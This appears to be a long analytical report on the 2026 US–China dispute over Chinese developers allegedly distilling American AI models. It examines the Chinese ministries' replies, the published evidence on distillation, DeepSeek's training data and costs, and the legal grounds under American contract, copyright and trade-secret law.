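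The ministry also objected to the involvement of security agencies. By having them issue the advisory, it said, Washington had turned the interests of a few companies and their investors into a matter of national security and let powerful state bodies meddle in ordinary business. It did not name the companies, but it probably meant OpenAI and Anthropic, which Caixin reports championed the investigation. A national security memorandum that the White House unveiled on 5 June required agencies to develop partnerships with private companies to protect advanced AI from malicious distillation. The agencies were therefore told to work with the companies, but not to do whatever the companies wanted, which weakens the ministry's first complaint. The complaint about interference is weaker still, because the agencies only gave advice.

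The ministry came closest to addressing the agencies' complaint when it attacked the American companies' terms of use. It said that some US developers abuse their competitive advantage by writing "broad geographic restrictions" and other unfair terms into user agreements, and that the advisory appeared to endorse those terms. If the terms are illegitimate, getting round them is not much of an offence. The Chinese expression used here for an unfair term, *bawang tiaokuan*, literally means "overlord clause", and Chinese consumers use it for things like a restaurant's ban on bringing your own drinks.

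This argument, new in September, is the ministry's most useful one because it would still apply even if every disguised account in the advisory were real. But it has gaps. The ministry singled out the rules on where customers may be located and did not specifically mention the rule against training competing models, which also binds American customers. It also did not mention China's own access controls, which SecureWorld says the resellers were evading too.

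People who followed the dispute in English probably missed the point about user agreements. Xinhua's English summary left it out, and so did AP's *China Hits Back at US Claims of 'Malicious' AI Distillation* (2026) and AFP's *China says US accusations of AI theft are 'groundless'* (2026).

The ministry attributed all of this to an American attempt to monopolize computing power and data. It did not explain how distillation relates to computing power. Presumably the reasoning is that the US restricts exports of advanced chips, and a developer with fewer chips can partly compensate by training on a stronger model's answers. If the US also stops distillation, its advantage in chips matters more.

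A crackdown on distillation would protect the American lead in this way only if Chinese companies gain something substantial from distilling American models, which is an awkward implication for the ministry. It could correctly reply that sanctions would hurt Chinese companies whether or not they distil. But it also complained that Washington was turning AI resources that should be "openly and fairly accessible" into the property of a few companies, which sounds like a claim to the outputs of American models.

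The ministry said the accusations reflected American "anxiety", and Treasury Secretary Bessent's remarks had made that claim easy to make. On 8 September, the day of the advisory, he told an audience in Dallas that "the Chinese distill our models and they can never get ahead of us", AP reported. *China dismisses US AI distillation claims, vows countermeasures* (Chen and Li, 2026), an article in the state newspaper Global Times, said Breitbart quoted him the same day as saying "there is no day after tomorrow if China wins at this".

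### The offer and the threat

The ministry put its offer of talks and its threat in the same closing paragraph. It wrote that the two presidents had agreed to hold an intergovernmental dialogue on AI, and that China was willing to have "constructive and professional discussions" with the US on the basis of equality and mutual benefit. The threat followed in a single sentence, and the ministry then said it hoped the two sides would manage risks through dialogue.

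It is unclear whether China was offering to talk about distillation. Just before the offer, the ministry referred to the challenges and risks of AI in general, which is closer to what Bessent had described in May. But it had also called distillation a technical and commercial matter, and the word "professional" would suit a discussion among specialists about which ways of collecting outputs are acceptable. Chinese regulators had reportedly been open to acting against genuine theft when they met American officials in Chengdu in July. The ministry set no precondition for the talks and did not ask the three agencies to withdraw the advisory, although in June it had demanded that the Pentagon revoke its listings of Chinese companies.

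Translated literally, the threat is that if the American side, in the name of fighting distillation, carries out actions that contain and suppress Chinese AI companies, China will certainly and resolutely take countermeasures.

The threat therefore applies only if the United States acts against Chinese AI companies and gives distillation as the reason. The advisory evidently did not count as such an action, since China answered it only with words. Sanctions on Moonshot for distilling Fable would clearly qualify. A lawsuit by Anthropic probably would not, because Anthropic is a private company. Blacklisting DeepSeek for helping China's armed forces would not meet the literal condition, though Beijing might well call the Commerce Department's stated reason a cover. A new act of Congress is harder to classify. The ministry complained that legislators as well as officials had been threatening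 sanctions this year, but a law that merely authorizes penalties does not yet suppress anyone.

Most translators render "in the name of" as "under the pretext of". In practice, that wording may leave Washington very little room to punish distillation, even though it seems to allow penalties for a real offence. The ministry would decide what counts as a pretext, and it had just declared the charge baseless in fact and law, so it would presumably treat any penalty for distillation as based on one.

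News services differed on how broad the condition for retaliation was. MLex's *China rebuffs US AI-distillation allegations, vows countermeasures* (2026) referred to measures that use the issue to suppress Chinese companies, which is close to the Chinese wording. China Economic Review's *China warns of retaliation against US AI distillation allegations* (2026), summarizing the South China Morning Post, referred to a pretext to contain China's AI sector. That would more clearly include a general measure, such as tighter limits on chip exports. The ministry mentioned only companies, but a chip rule that affected all of them and was justified by distillation would be hard to exclude from its condition.

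The ministry did not say what measures it would take, against whom, under which law or how soon. American companies with business in China cannot plan for such a threat, but they have a reason to lobby against sanctions. If the ministry had named three targets, other companies could have worried less. The ministry also avoided committing to a response before it knew the size of the American penalty, which matters because it had matched its penalties fairly closely to Washington's in June and August.

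### Harder than in July

The Chinese texts of the two warnings differ in several places. The ministry's July statement is the source for the middle column:

| | 27 July | 9 September |
|---|---|---|
| Trigger | Any action that does substantive harm to China's interests (实质性损害中方利益) | Action to contain and suppress Chinese AI companies in the name of fighting distillation (以打击蒸馏为名) |
| Certainty | China "will" act (将) | China "will certainly" act (必将) |
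| Response | "All necessary measures" (一切必要措施) | Measures to counter the action (采取措施予以反制) |
| Aim | To safeguard China's legitimate rights and interests | To counter the American action |
| Talks | A hope for more dialogue on AI | Willingness to hold discussions, with a reference to the AI dialogue the presidents had agreed to |

The warning hardened between July and September, though this is hard to see in English translation because July's "all necessary measures" sounds more sweeping than September's "countermeasures". The July wording is close to a stock phrase. A China Daily report from September 2025 contains the same promise of "necessary measures" to protect Chinese companies, made after Washington sanctioned some of them shortly before trade talks in Spain. The September word for countering, *fanzhi*, is more specific, as it is the usual Chinese term for penalties like those the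 ministry imposed in August. The added "certainly" also makes it more embarrassing for the ministry to do nothing. Xinhua translated it as "surely", while AP conveyed only the ministry's resolve.

The trigger for retaliation also became broader in one way and narrower in another. Under the July wording, Beijing would have had to claim that an American action had done substantive harm. In September it was enough for Washington to act against the companies over distillation, even if the action did little damage. That would include sanctions on a company with hardly any American business, which the July wording might not have covered. But the July warning covered harmful actions of any kind, while the September one covers only actions that Washington connects with distillation.

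So the ministry made a firmer promise about a narrower set of cases. This probably made the threat more credible, because Washington could more easily tell what would trigger retaliation, and China would look weaker if it then failed to respond.

### Mao Ning's answer to AFP

AFP's reporter asked Mao about the accusation that Chinese laboratories were "stealing the capabilities of U.S. models", and mentioned the agencies' claim that such campaigns "form the core" of the companies' strategies. According to the Chinese Foreign Ministry's English transcript, she attributed China's AI development to greater self-reliance in science and technology and a commitment to open cooperation. She said she hoped the US would "earnestly act on the important common understandings reached between the two presidents" and stop making false allegations. She added that the two countries, as major AI powers, should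 step up their cooperation.

Chinese officials often pair self-reliance with open cooperation, as the Commerce Ministry had done in July. The pairing is convenient here because it lets them reject the charge that Chinese companies owe their progress to American models without denying that those companies may have learned something from abroad.

Mao also said "I have not read the specific report", a remark her ministry left out of the English transcript. The Paper's *美国指责中国AI公司蒸馏美企，外交部回应* (2026), from a Shanghai news site, quotes her as beginning with it, and Global Times' *US should refrain from making unfounded accusations against China* (2026) confirms it in English. It is less certain what she had not read, because The Paper has *baogao*, which would mean the advisory itself, but Legal Daily has *baodao*, a news report.

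The ministry does not remove every such remark. In the same transcript, Mao says she is "not familiar with the specifics" of a hacking tool aimed at the Chinese app WeChat, and not sure what happened at a forum where the Philippine defence secretary criticized China. Perhaps the editors removed the similar admission because they thought it conflicted with "false allegations". It does weaken that phrase somewhat, at least if she meant the advisory.

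Chinese outlets also reported the accusation differently. The state broadcaster CCTV described it as "copying" American technology. In Legal Daily's version, the reporter asked about industrial-scale theft of commercial secrets, a much more serious legal charge. In The Paper's version, distillation would steal America's AI "strategy", apparently a garbled translation of the English question.

AFP and AP translated Mao's answer themselves, and both quoted her as urging the US to "refrain from making unfounded accusations". The official English version is "stop leveling false allegations". The Chinese adjective, *bushi*, means untrue, so the official version is closer to the original. It is also slightly stronger, because an unfounded accusation can still turn out to be correct. Both agencies quoted her on self-reliance but left out the half of the sentence that credited open cooperation, and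 neither reported her appeal to the presidents' understandings. These omissions made her sound a little more nationalistic than she had been.

Mao was milder than her colleague Guo Jiakun had been in April, when he called the American claims a "slanderous smear", according to AFP's *China calls US accusations of AI technology theft 'baseless'* (2026). A summit was also approaching then, so timing alone does not explain the change. But Mao could appeal to an agreement between the presidents, which Guo could not do in April.

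### What the replies left out

Neither ministry discussed any company by name. Neither disputed that requests had passed through resellers and intermediary services, or that companies had bought premium subscriptions in bulk and shared them among developers. The Next Web called Mao's reply "a diplomatic answer to a technical document", a description that also largely fits the Commerce Ministry's reply, although it was longer. The Next Web thought that neither government wanted a detailed argument just before the presidents met. The Commerce Ministry repeatedly accused Washington of suppressing competition, so The Next Web was wrong to say that neither government had mentioned the commercial side of the dispute.

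Neither ministry denied the three agencies' allegation that the Chinese government likely knew about the campaigns. This was the most conspicuous omission in their replies, because officials were better placed to answer that allegation than any other in the advisory. The lack of a denial is only weak evidence that the allegation is true, because spokespeople often avoid repeating an accusation even to reject it. A flat denial would also be risky for a ministry that cannot be sure what every other part of the government knew.

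Neither ministry responded to the agencies' warning, which Chen and Li quote, that distillation could strengthen China's military and cyberattack capabilities. That warning was a central part of the security agencies' justification for the advisory.

The ministries also did not mention the advisory's mistakes, such as the release dates that don't fit the DeepSeek entry and the inclusion of the freely downloadable gpt-oss-20b on Moonshot's list. Either example would have given some support to the claim that the charge had no basis in fact. Perhaps nobody in Beijing had time to check within a day, or perhaps the ministries preferred to reject the whole document because correcting one entry would invite questions about the others.

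### The embassy and the companies

In an emailed reply, Liu Chang, a spokesperson for China's embassy in Washington, called the accusations a "deliberate attack on China's development and progress in the AI industry" and said that politicizing trade and technology would stifle AI advances worldwide, according to Bloomberg's *US Says Alibaba, DeepSeek Have ‘Systematically’ Siphoned AI Models* (2026). In April, the embassy's denial had included an assurance about protecting intellectual property, as TechRadar reported. Liu's remarks in Bloomberg contain no such assurance, and neither ministry offered one.

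None of the six companies immediately answered Bloomberg's requests for comment. AFP contacted all of them except StepFun, which it could not immediately reach, and Moonshot declined to comment. In July, Moonshot had rejected suggestions that Kimi K3's performance came from distillation, according to NDTV's *China Accuses US Of "AI Hegemonism" Amid Row Over Copied Models*.

A company that faces possible sanctions has good reasons to let its government speak for it, because anything it says about its training data could end up in a sanctions file or a lawsuit, even if it has done nothing wrong. As a result, however, the public defence came from two ministries that gave no sign of having asked the people who knew what had gone into the models.

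### How the media presented the replies

Chinese-language outlets led with the accusations against Washington. Yicai and CCTV (2026) ran the same headline about a baseless charge and typical double standards. The Communist Party journal *Qiushi* reposted a story with a headline about technological hegemony and the monopoly of computing power, and Wallstreetcn's *商务部：美方AI蒸馏指控是推行科技霸权、搞算力垄断，中方坚决反对* made the same accusations. All four outlets included the threat in the text but not in the headline.

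Coverage for readers abroad often emphasized the threat. MLex and China Economic Review both led with it, and Global Times, in its English edition, promised countermeasures in the headline. AFP did not report the threat at all. These choices may just reflect what each outlet thought would interest its audience. Still, Chinese readers who skimmed the headlines would have seen a story about American injustice, while foreign readers would have seen one about a possible trade penalty.

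Chen and Li gave the most detailed interpretation in state media. They said the agencies had provided no evidence, which is a fair complaint about the entries on individual companies. Liu Wei, who directs a laboratory at Beijing University of Posts and Telecommunications, told them that Washington was forcibly linking companies' technical work to the Chinese government and military to justify further sanctions. Bloomberg wrote, more neutrally, that the advisory might speed up efforts in Congress to punish Chinese companies.

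Chen and Li also cited the popularity of Chinese models. On OpenRouter, a service that passes developers' requests to many different models, Chinese models had been used more than American ones for 19 weeks running, and four of the world's five most-used models in the first week of September were Chinese. These figures help explain why American companies might worry about Chinese competition, but they are not evidence of how the Chinese companies trained their models. The leading model that week came from Tencent, which the agencies had not accused.

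### Why the ministries sounded different

The two ministries replied differently largely because they do different jobs. The Commerce Ministry runs China's export controls and had penalized American companies twice since June, so a threat from it is credible. The Foreign Ministry was preparing for Xi's visit to the US on 24 September. It also conducts China's AI diplomacy and has a coordinator for AI affairs, Sun Xiaobo. In Shanghai in July, Sun promoted Xi's plans for global AI governance, according to the ministry's *Coordinator for AI Affairs of the Ministry of Foreign Affairs* (2026). The ministry is asking other countries to join a Chinese-led AI organization, which gives it a strong reason to talk about openness.

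The circumstances also mattered, because Mao was answering a question aloud on the first afternoon after the advisory came out, while the Commerce Ministry had several more hours to choose its words.

The contrast between the ministries is easy to exaggerate. The Foreign Ministry issues warnings too, as it did in June after the Pentagon listed Alibaba. The Commerce Ministry also made the more concrete offer of talks, while Mao called for cooperation in general terms and never mentioned the AI dialogue. It made sense for the same ministry to make both the offer and the threat, because the Americans would then be dealing with officials who could withhold the penalties. Xi was due in the US in 15 days, and a conditional threat let Beijing warn Bessent against sanctions without penalizing anyone before the visit.

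## How well the evidence supports each side's factual claims

The US government withheld the records behind its accusations, and the Chinese government rejected the accusations without offering any records. Outsiders can still check some of what the two governments said against published work. Chinese researchers had been writing openly about distilling American models since at least 2024, and DeepSeek has published a good deal about how it trained V3 and R1.

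### Chinese developers' use of American outputs

In an investigation carried by AsiaOne on 17 November 2026, Reuters reporters reviewed more than 300 Chinese academic papers, patents, corporate disclosures, recruitment notices and government documents. They concluded that distillation had spread from academic experiments into mainstream industrial use. In these documents, researchers had American models answer questions, write code and solve hard problems. Companies then developed software to automate the process, and specialist workers prepared the material for training smaller Chinese models. A former Alibaba engineer said the method is attractive because a team pays for an expensive answer once and can then train on it repeatedly.

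Some of the papers describe in detail how researchers used the output of OpenAI's models to train other models. In November 2024, researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University selected about 5,000 answers from OpenAI's reasoning model o1, had GPT-4o mini translate them, and used the resulting 10,750 bilingual examples to further train Alibaba's Qwen2.5-72B. An Alibaba team reported in April 2025 that it had GPT-4 and GPT-4o write non-Chinese text for training. The team improved and graded this text, then used it to train smaller Qwen models. In February 2026, researchers from Shanghai Jiao Tong and the food-delivery company Meituan had GPT-4o write plans for coordinating several AI agents on programming problems, and used the plans to help train a smaller model to write such plans itself.

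Chinese developers have distilled American models, and researchers at one of the six accused companies have described doing so in published work. They named the models they distilled, which suggests they didn't think they had anything to hide.

The papers describe something much smaller than the campaigns the US agencies alleged, though. A set of 10,750 examples is the size of a research project. GPT-4o was almost two years old when the Meituan paper came out, and Reuters did not link any of the three projects to a company's flagship model. The papers also don't show the use of fraudulent accounts or resellers. A collection of documents about distillation can't establish what share of Chinese AI development depends on it.

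Reuters had already reviewed more than 80 papers and patents from military and security-linked institutions for a story AsiaOne published as *Chinese military researchers tap US AI models to train defence systems* (2026). Researchers at those institutions had used outputs from OpenAI's and Anthropic's models to train Chinese systems for defence purposes. This supports the agencies' warning about military uses better than anything in the Alibaba or Meituan papers.

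The Chinese government documents covered by the November review encourage distillation, partly to make AI cheaper and easier to use in manufacturing, but they do not instruct companies to distil American models. A government that promotes the technique presumably has some idea of which models the country's developers distil. This makes the agencies' claim of "likely" awareness more plausible, but it is not evidence that officials knew about disguised accounts.

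The evidence for the large covert campaigns still comes mainly from American companies. Besides Anthropic's figures, there is OpenAI's statement to the House committee, reported by Caixin Global, that most of the adversarial activity it saw came from China, with occasional traces from Russia. Just Security's *The Case for Imposing Costs on China's AI Distillation Campaigns* reports that Google's threat-intelligence group documented similar attempts to extract Gemini's abilities. It also reports that in 2024 Microsoft's security researchers saw people allegedly affiliated with DeepSeek taking large volumes of data through OpenAI's API.

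Four companies have reported similar behaviour, which is fairly strong evidence that the campaigns happened. All four compete with the accused companies, and Microsoft is also a major investor in OpenAI. But in July 2026 Microsoft signed Jensen Huang's letter defending distillation, so it can't simply be hostile to the practice.

### DeepSeek's account of its training data

DeepSeek has answered the charge in more detail than the Chinese government has. The DeepSeek-AI Team (2025) wrote in the supplement to its *Nature* paper, *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning*, that it had trained V3-Base, the model underneath both V3 and R1, only on ordinary web pages and e-books. It conceded that some of those pages contained "a significant number of OpenAI-model-generated answers", from which the model may have learned indirectly, but said it had not intentionally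 added OpenAI's output in the last phase of this training. DeepSeek's researchers also told the paper's referees that R1 did not learn by copying reasoning examples from OpenAI's models, according to Scientific American's *Secrets of DeepSeek AI Model Revealed in Landmark Paper*.

DeepSeek's description of how it built R1 gives the denial some support. It went roughly like this:

1. The team trained V3-Base by reinforcement learning on problems with answers that a program could check. In mathematics, a right answer scored 1 and a wrong one 0. The model, called R1-Zero at this stage, saw no worked solutions.
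2. R1-Zero produced several solutions to each of thousands of problems. The team kept the correct and readable ones, had V3 tidy them up, and used the results to start training R1.
3. After a round of reinforcement learning, the new model generated about 600,000 correct reasoning examples. The team added about 200,000 examples of other kinds, such as writing and translation, some of them from V3's training data.
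4. It trained V3-Base on all 800,000 and finished with more reinforcement learning.

During the first stage, R1-Zero's accuracy on the hardest problems in a standard mathematics test rose from about 55% to 90%. It also began to check its own work. The word "wait", often a sign that a model is reconsidering, hardly appeared early in training and became common only after about 8,000 steps. If DeepSeek had used OpenAI's examples to teach the model to reason, it would probably have shown such habits from the start. OpenAI also hid o1's full chain of thought, so DeepSeek had less reasoning to copy.

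But reinforcement learning can only strengthen correct answers that the model already produces some of the time, as Subbarao Kambhampati, a computer scientist at Arizona State University, pointed out in Science News' *A look under the hood of DeepSeek’s AI models*. If the right answer is among the 15 that a model ranks as most probable, training can move it to the top. V3-Base was more accurate than GPT-4o on the reasoning problems. If that is partly because it was trained on OpenAI's answers from the web, then R1's ability also comes partly from OpenAI. Nobody outside DeepSeek can measure how much, because the company has not published the training data. An academic critic complained in *Why Did I Criticize That AI Paper* that the main text of the *Nature* paper describes that data in a single sentence.

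DeepSeek's denial to the referees is also narrow, covering only reasoning examples from OpenAI's models. R1's training set also has about 178,000 general examples, including creative writing, open-ended questions and role-play. Most of the other abilities on the agencies' list, such as question answering and creative writing, resemble this general category. DeepSeek could have told the referees the truth and still have taken some of these general examples from American models.

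Another possible route is through suppliers. The *DeepSeek Transparency Report*, from Stanford's Center for Research on Foundation Models, quotes DeepSeek as saying that it obtains proprietary datasets from third-party providers under signed agreements. A supplier could have used Claude or GPT to write such a dataset, with or without DeepSeek's knowledge. There is no evidence that this happened, but a statement about DeepSeek's own conduct would not rule it out.

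The DeepSeek-AI Team wrote in its testing section that o1's API was hard to reach from mainland China, so the team copied o1's scores from official reports. Yet it used GPT-4 Turbo to judge answers in two of its benchmarks. This is not distillation, but it shows that DeepSeek could get answers from at least one OpenAI model even though OpenAI does not offer its services in China.

### Is distillation the core of their progress?

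Comparing the scale of the campaigns with how much data a model needs is one way to test the agencies' inference from that scale. Anthropic counted exchanges, not tokens, so the comparison requires assuming a length for each exchange. A round figure of 1,000 tokens roughly fits the agencies' ratio of billions of tokens to millions of requests.

DeepSeek trained V3-Base on 14.8 trillion tokens, according to its *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024). By DeepSeek's figures, the dataset it used for R1 and for six smaller models it distilled from R1 has 804,745 examples averaging 5,355 tokens, or 4.3 billion tokens in all.

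| Data | Examples or exchanges | Tokens | Share of V3-Base's 14.8 trillion tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek's exchanges with Claude | 150,000 | 0.15 billion | 0.001% |
| Moonshot's exchanges with Claude | 3.4 million | 3.4 billion | 0.02% |
| MiniMax's exchanges with Claude | 13 million | 13 billion | 0.09% |
| All three, as Anthropic totalled them | 16 million | 16 billion | 0.11% |
| Alibaba's exchanges with Claude | 28.8 million | 28.8 billion | 0.19% |
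| R1's fine-tuning set | 804,745 | 4.3 billion | 0.03% |

The exchanges are tiny compared with the data for pretraining, the long first stage in which a model learns from a huge body of text. Even if each of the 16 million exchanges were as long as an average example in R1's set, they would contain 86 billion tokens, about 0.6% of the 14.8 trillion used in pretraining. A company could not have built a frontier model from these outputs alone.

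Sixteen million exchanges is a lot of data for fine-tuning. It is 20 times the number of examples in the set DeepSeek used for R1, and even by the lower estimate, the exchanges contain nearly four times as many tokens. A distiller would discard many of them, but could discard 95% and still have about as many examples as R1's set. DeepSeek itself is an exception, because the 150,000 exchanges Anthropic attributed to it are less than a fifth of the number in that set, though this leaves out anything it took from OpenAI or anyone else.

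The later stages of training can matter far more than their size suggests, so the small share of pretraining data doesn't prove the companies right. Turning V3-Base into R1 took 147,000 hours of chip time, about 5% of what V3 needed. R1 solved 79.8% of the problems in AIME 2024, an American mathematics competition, while V3 solved 39.2%. On the programming site Codeforces, R1 would have beaten about 96% of human competitors and V3 about 59%. If Claude's answers did for another company's model what R1-Zero's answers helped to do for R1, it would be reasonable to call them central.

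DeepSeek has also tested how much a student model can learn this way. For its first paper on R1, in January 2025, it trained one version of a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model only on the 800,000 examples, and another through long reinforcement learning without them. The distilled version solved about 73% of the AIME problems, and the other 47%. The smaller model therefore learned far more from a strong teacher than from its own trial and error, at a much lower cost. But the distilled version did not quite match R1, and DeepSeek concluded that advancing the frontier might still require stronger base models and more reinforcement learning.

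DeepSeek owned the teacher model and had its complete chains of thought, which a company distilling Claude through resellers would lack, so the result is better read as an upper estimate of what the accused companies could gain from the same number of examples. It also applies to mathematical reasoning, where a program can check the answers and discard the bad ones, which it can't do for legal writing.

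A US official told Reuters that Washington considers industrial-scale distillation the main reason Chinese models have narrowed the gap, according to AsiaOne. But two people familiar with Chinese developers' operations said it was only one factor, alongside advances in engineering, algorithms, data and model design. Reuters wrote that distillation can't reproduce all of a leading model's capabilities or remove the need for advanced computing power. The Shanghai Jiao Tong researchers who distilled o1 warned that relying too much on distillation could stifle innovation and leave developers waiting for others' breakthroughs.

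Even some American supporters of penalties claim less than the agencies did. Just Security quoted Dmitri Alperovitch, chair of the think tank Silverado Policy Accelerator, as calling distillation "part of the reason" for China's rapid progress. The same article, which argues for sanctions, says the gain from any one campaign is hard to measure from outside and probably depends on the skill being distilled, the model and the distiller's competence.

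Just Security estimates that Chinese models have trailed American ones by about seven months on average since 2023. It also cites a Federal Reserve analysis that puts the US share of the world's high-end AI computing capacity at about 74% and China's at 14%. Seven months is a small gap for a country with less than a fifth of its rival's capacity. Distillation could explain part of the small gap, but so could the open publication of research, or better engineering forced on developers by a shortage of chips.

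American officials have also attributed Chinese companies' progress to their having more chips than they should. A senior official said in February 2026 that the US believed DeepSeek had trained its latest model on smuggled Blackwell chips, which were then Nvidia's fastest. Chinese companies have also rented American chips through foreign cloud providers and physically carried training data to computing centres in Southeast Asia. A company may well both smuggle chips and distil Claude, but the more of its progress is due to the chips, the less is due to distillation.

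The agencies therefore claim more than their evidence supports. Their claim is most plausible for MiniMax and Alibaba, which allegedly collected enough model outputs to supply much of their fine-tuning data. The original R1 is the least plausible case, because DeepSeek has explained in some detail how it developed that model's reasoning by other means.

### The $5.6 million figure

The $5.6 million that the agencies called misleading comes from the *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* and is the product of two numbers, the hours of chip time V3 used and a price per hour:

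| Stage | Hours on Nvidia H800 chips | Cost at $2 an hour |
|---|---|---|
| Pretraining | 2,664,000 | $5.328 million |
| Training on longer texts | 119,000 | $0.238 million |
| Fine-tuning and reinforcement learning | 5,000 | $0.010 million |
| Total | 2,788,000 | $5.576 million |

The first entry is 2.664 million hours because pretraining took 180,000 hours per trillion tokens and used 14.8 trillion tokens. The $2 per hour is an assumed rental price. DeepSeek trained V3 on its own cluster of 2,048 chips, so it did not pay anyone $5.576 million for this run.

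The number of chip hours DeepSeek reported for V3 is believable. *LLM Architecture, Scaling Laws, and Economics* (2025) used general formulas for the computation a model of this size needs, and predicted about 2.5 million hours. It predicted a cost of only $2.9 million because it assumed cheaper chip time. *Buy versus Build an LLM* (2026) gives figures for other models that can be compared with V3's. Apertus, a Swiss research model, was trained on about 15 trillion tokens and took about 6 million hours on comparable chips. Apertus uses all of its 70 billion parameters for every token, while V3 uses only 37 billion of its 671 billion for each. Apertus needed about 1.9 times as much arithmetic as V3 and took 2.2 times as many hours. OpenAI's open-weight gpt-oss, with 120 billion parameters, took 2.1 million hours. DeepSeek was efficient, but distillation isn't needed to explain the number of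 hours it reported.

DeepSeek wrote in the same paragraph that the number excludes the cost of "prior research and ablation experiments on architectures, algorithms, or data". An ablation experiment trains a version of the model with one component changed or removed, to find out whether that component helps. Developers may run many of these before the final run, and some fail. The calculation only multiplies chip time by a price, so it also excludes the cost of salaries, data and buying the chips.

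The figure doesn't cover R1 either, although people often quote it as R1's cost. The DeepSeek-AI Team later put the additional cost of R1 at $294,000, again at $2 per GPU hour. That brings the total to about $5.9 million, excluding preliminary experiments on a smaller model.

DeepSeek's $5.6 million is a fair figure for one training run, but it is very misleading as an estimate of what it costs to become a company that can do such a run. People who compared it with the billions that American laboratories spend were matching a single run against entire research budgets. DeepSeek stated clearly that the figure left out other costs, but it also wrote that its "total training costs" came to "only" that amount, which invited the comparison.

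The agencies' own objection, that the figure leaves out the distilled data, is weaker. In 2025 Anthropic charged $15 per million tokens for the output of its Claude Sonnet models. At that price, all 16 billion tokens in the estimate above would cost about $240,000, which would raise DeepSeek's figure by about 4%. Resellers charged less. The cost of developing the models that produced the data would be far larger, if that is what the agencies meant, but companies don't include their suppliers' research budgets in their own costs. DeepSeek also published the figure in December 2024, before most of the American models on the agencies' list existed.

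### American companies' use of Chinese models

The Commerce Ministry said that research reports by American companies disclose distillation of Chinese models, but it did not name the companies. Nvidia is the most likely candidate. In its May 2025 technical report on the Llama-Nemotron models, Nvidia described fine-tuning them on reasoning examples generated by DeepSeek's R1, which is distillation. It also published a large collection of the training data, including R1's answers, for other developers to use. The US government now accuses DeepSeek of distillation as well.

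Nvidia's experience also supports the view that distillation is powerful but limited. Training on R1's answers brought Nvidia's largest model close to R1 in reasoning, and the company then used reinforcement learning to surpass R1.

However, DeepSeek had released R1 under the permissive MIT licence and stated explicitly that users could distil it to train other models. Alibaba has released many Qwen models under the similarly permissive Apache 2.0 licence. Its own licence for Qwen2.5-72B requires anyone who trains a model on the outputs and then distributes it to display a credit to Qwen.

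The ministry was therefore probably right about the fact but wrong to treat it as proof of a double standard, because DeepSeek had permitted what Anthropic and OpenAI forbid. Its contrast between open Chinese models and closed American ones raises the question of how companies should behave, which research reports can't answer.

Much of the other evidence cited for American reliance on China concerns the use of Chinese models rather than distillation from them. The Star's *As US battles China on AI, some companies choose Chinese* (2025) describes a growing number of American programmers and companies adopting Chinese open models. In *Two Loops*, a paper for a commission that advises the US Congress, Luong (2026) counted more than 100,000 derivatives of Qwen on Hugging Face, the largest family of derivatives on the site. Most are adapted or compressed copies of the published model, and developers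 anywhere in the world can make them. Meta's Muse Glimmer is not clear evidence of distillation from Chinese models either, because the models it was distilled from may well have been Meta's own larger ones.

Chinese and US developers have benefited from each other's open models. DeepSeek, for example, distilled R1 into six smaller models, four built on Qwen and two on Meta's Llama.

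## Whether training on another company's outputs breaks the law

The Commerce Ministry overstated its case when it said the American accusation has no legal basis. If the six companies did what the agencies allege, they or their suppliers broke the American developers' terms of use, and breach of contract is a legal basis, though a modest one. Washington's use of the word "theft" is also hard to justify, because in American law the word best fits trade secrets, and a trade-secret claim would be difficult to win.

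Lee (2026) argues in *The Law of Knowledge Distillation* that the legal stakes depend on how the distiller gained access to the teacher model and what limits applied. Training a student model is not usually the legal problem.

### Breach of contract

To win a contract case, a developer has to show that it had a valid agreement with the customer, that it kept its own side, that the customer broke a term, and that the breach caused a loss. The breach is the easiest of these to show, because Anthropic and OpenAI expressly forbid customers to train competing models on their outputs.

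Finding the right defendant is harder, because a contract generally binds only those who agreed to it. If Moonshot bought access from a reseller, the reseller accepted Anthropic's terms and Moonshot may never have seen them. Anthropic could instead accuse Moonshot of inducing the reseller to break its contract, but it would have to prove that Moonshot knew about the contract and intended the breach. Monash Lens' *AI distillation and the law* points out that proxies and split accounts make it hard to prove who acted, what they intended and what measurable harm they caused.

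A distiller could also argue that federal copyright law overrides the contractual ban on training. Courts have disagreed about when this happens. In *ProCD v. Zeidenberg* (1996), an appeals court enforced a licence that restricted the use of telephone listings, which copyright did not protect. *Bowers v. Baystate* (2003) upheld a contractual ban on reverse engineering (taking a product apart to learn how it works). But in 2022 another appeals court rejected the website Genius's contract claim against Google for copying song lyrics, because it was too similar to a copyright claim. The developers' best reply, from *ProCD*, is that a contract differs from copyright because it binds only the people who accept it, rather than everyone. This reply is weaker against a company that bought the model's outputs from a reseller.

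Breach of contract is not a crime, and a developer that won a lawsuit over one might still collect little, because it would have to put a dollar figure on the harm and find assets that an American court could reach.

### Copyright

A copyright claim requires a valid copyright and the copying of original expression. American law protects only works with a human author. In *Thaler v. Perlmutter* (2025), a federal appeals court upheld the Copyright Office's refusal to register an image whose listed author was a machine. Most of Claude's answers are therefore not protected by copyright. A person may own the parts they wrote or creatively arranged, but that person would normally be the customer.

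The developers' terms further weaken the claim because they give business customers ownership of the output. A developer might reply that a customer who breaks the terms loses that ownership, but that would not help the developer if the output has no copyright. Copyright can protect the model's software code, but *Responding to AI Distillation Without Panic* (Sokhansanj, 2026) points out that distillation does not copy that code.

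The most helpful decision for the developers is probably *Thomson Reuters v. Ross Intelligence* (2025). Ross had trained a legal search tool on summaries from Westlaw, a rival's research service. A federal judge in Delaware rejected its defence of fair use, the rule that allows some copying without permission, partly because Ross was building a competitor. But human editors had written Westlaw's summaries, so there was a copyright to infringe. Ross appealed.

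### Trade secrets

The Defend Trade Secrets Act of 2016 lets a company sue over information that it has taken reasonable steps to keep secret and that is valuable because others do not know it. The company must also show that the defendant acquired, used or disclosed the secret wrongfully. In a distillation case, this would usually mean acquiring it by "improper means".

The first difficulty in a trade secret claim is identifying the secret. Developers sell individual answers to anyone who opens an account, so those answers are not secret. Mondaq's *Understanding AI Distillation in the Trade Secret Context* quotes the developers' best theory, which is that the secret is "the aggregate of learned representations", meaning everything the model has learned at a cost of billions of dollars. One answer reveals almost none of this, but several million might reveal enough to build a competing model.

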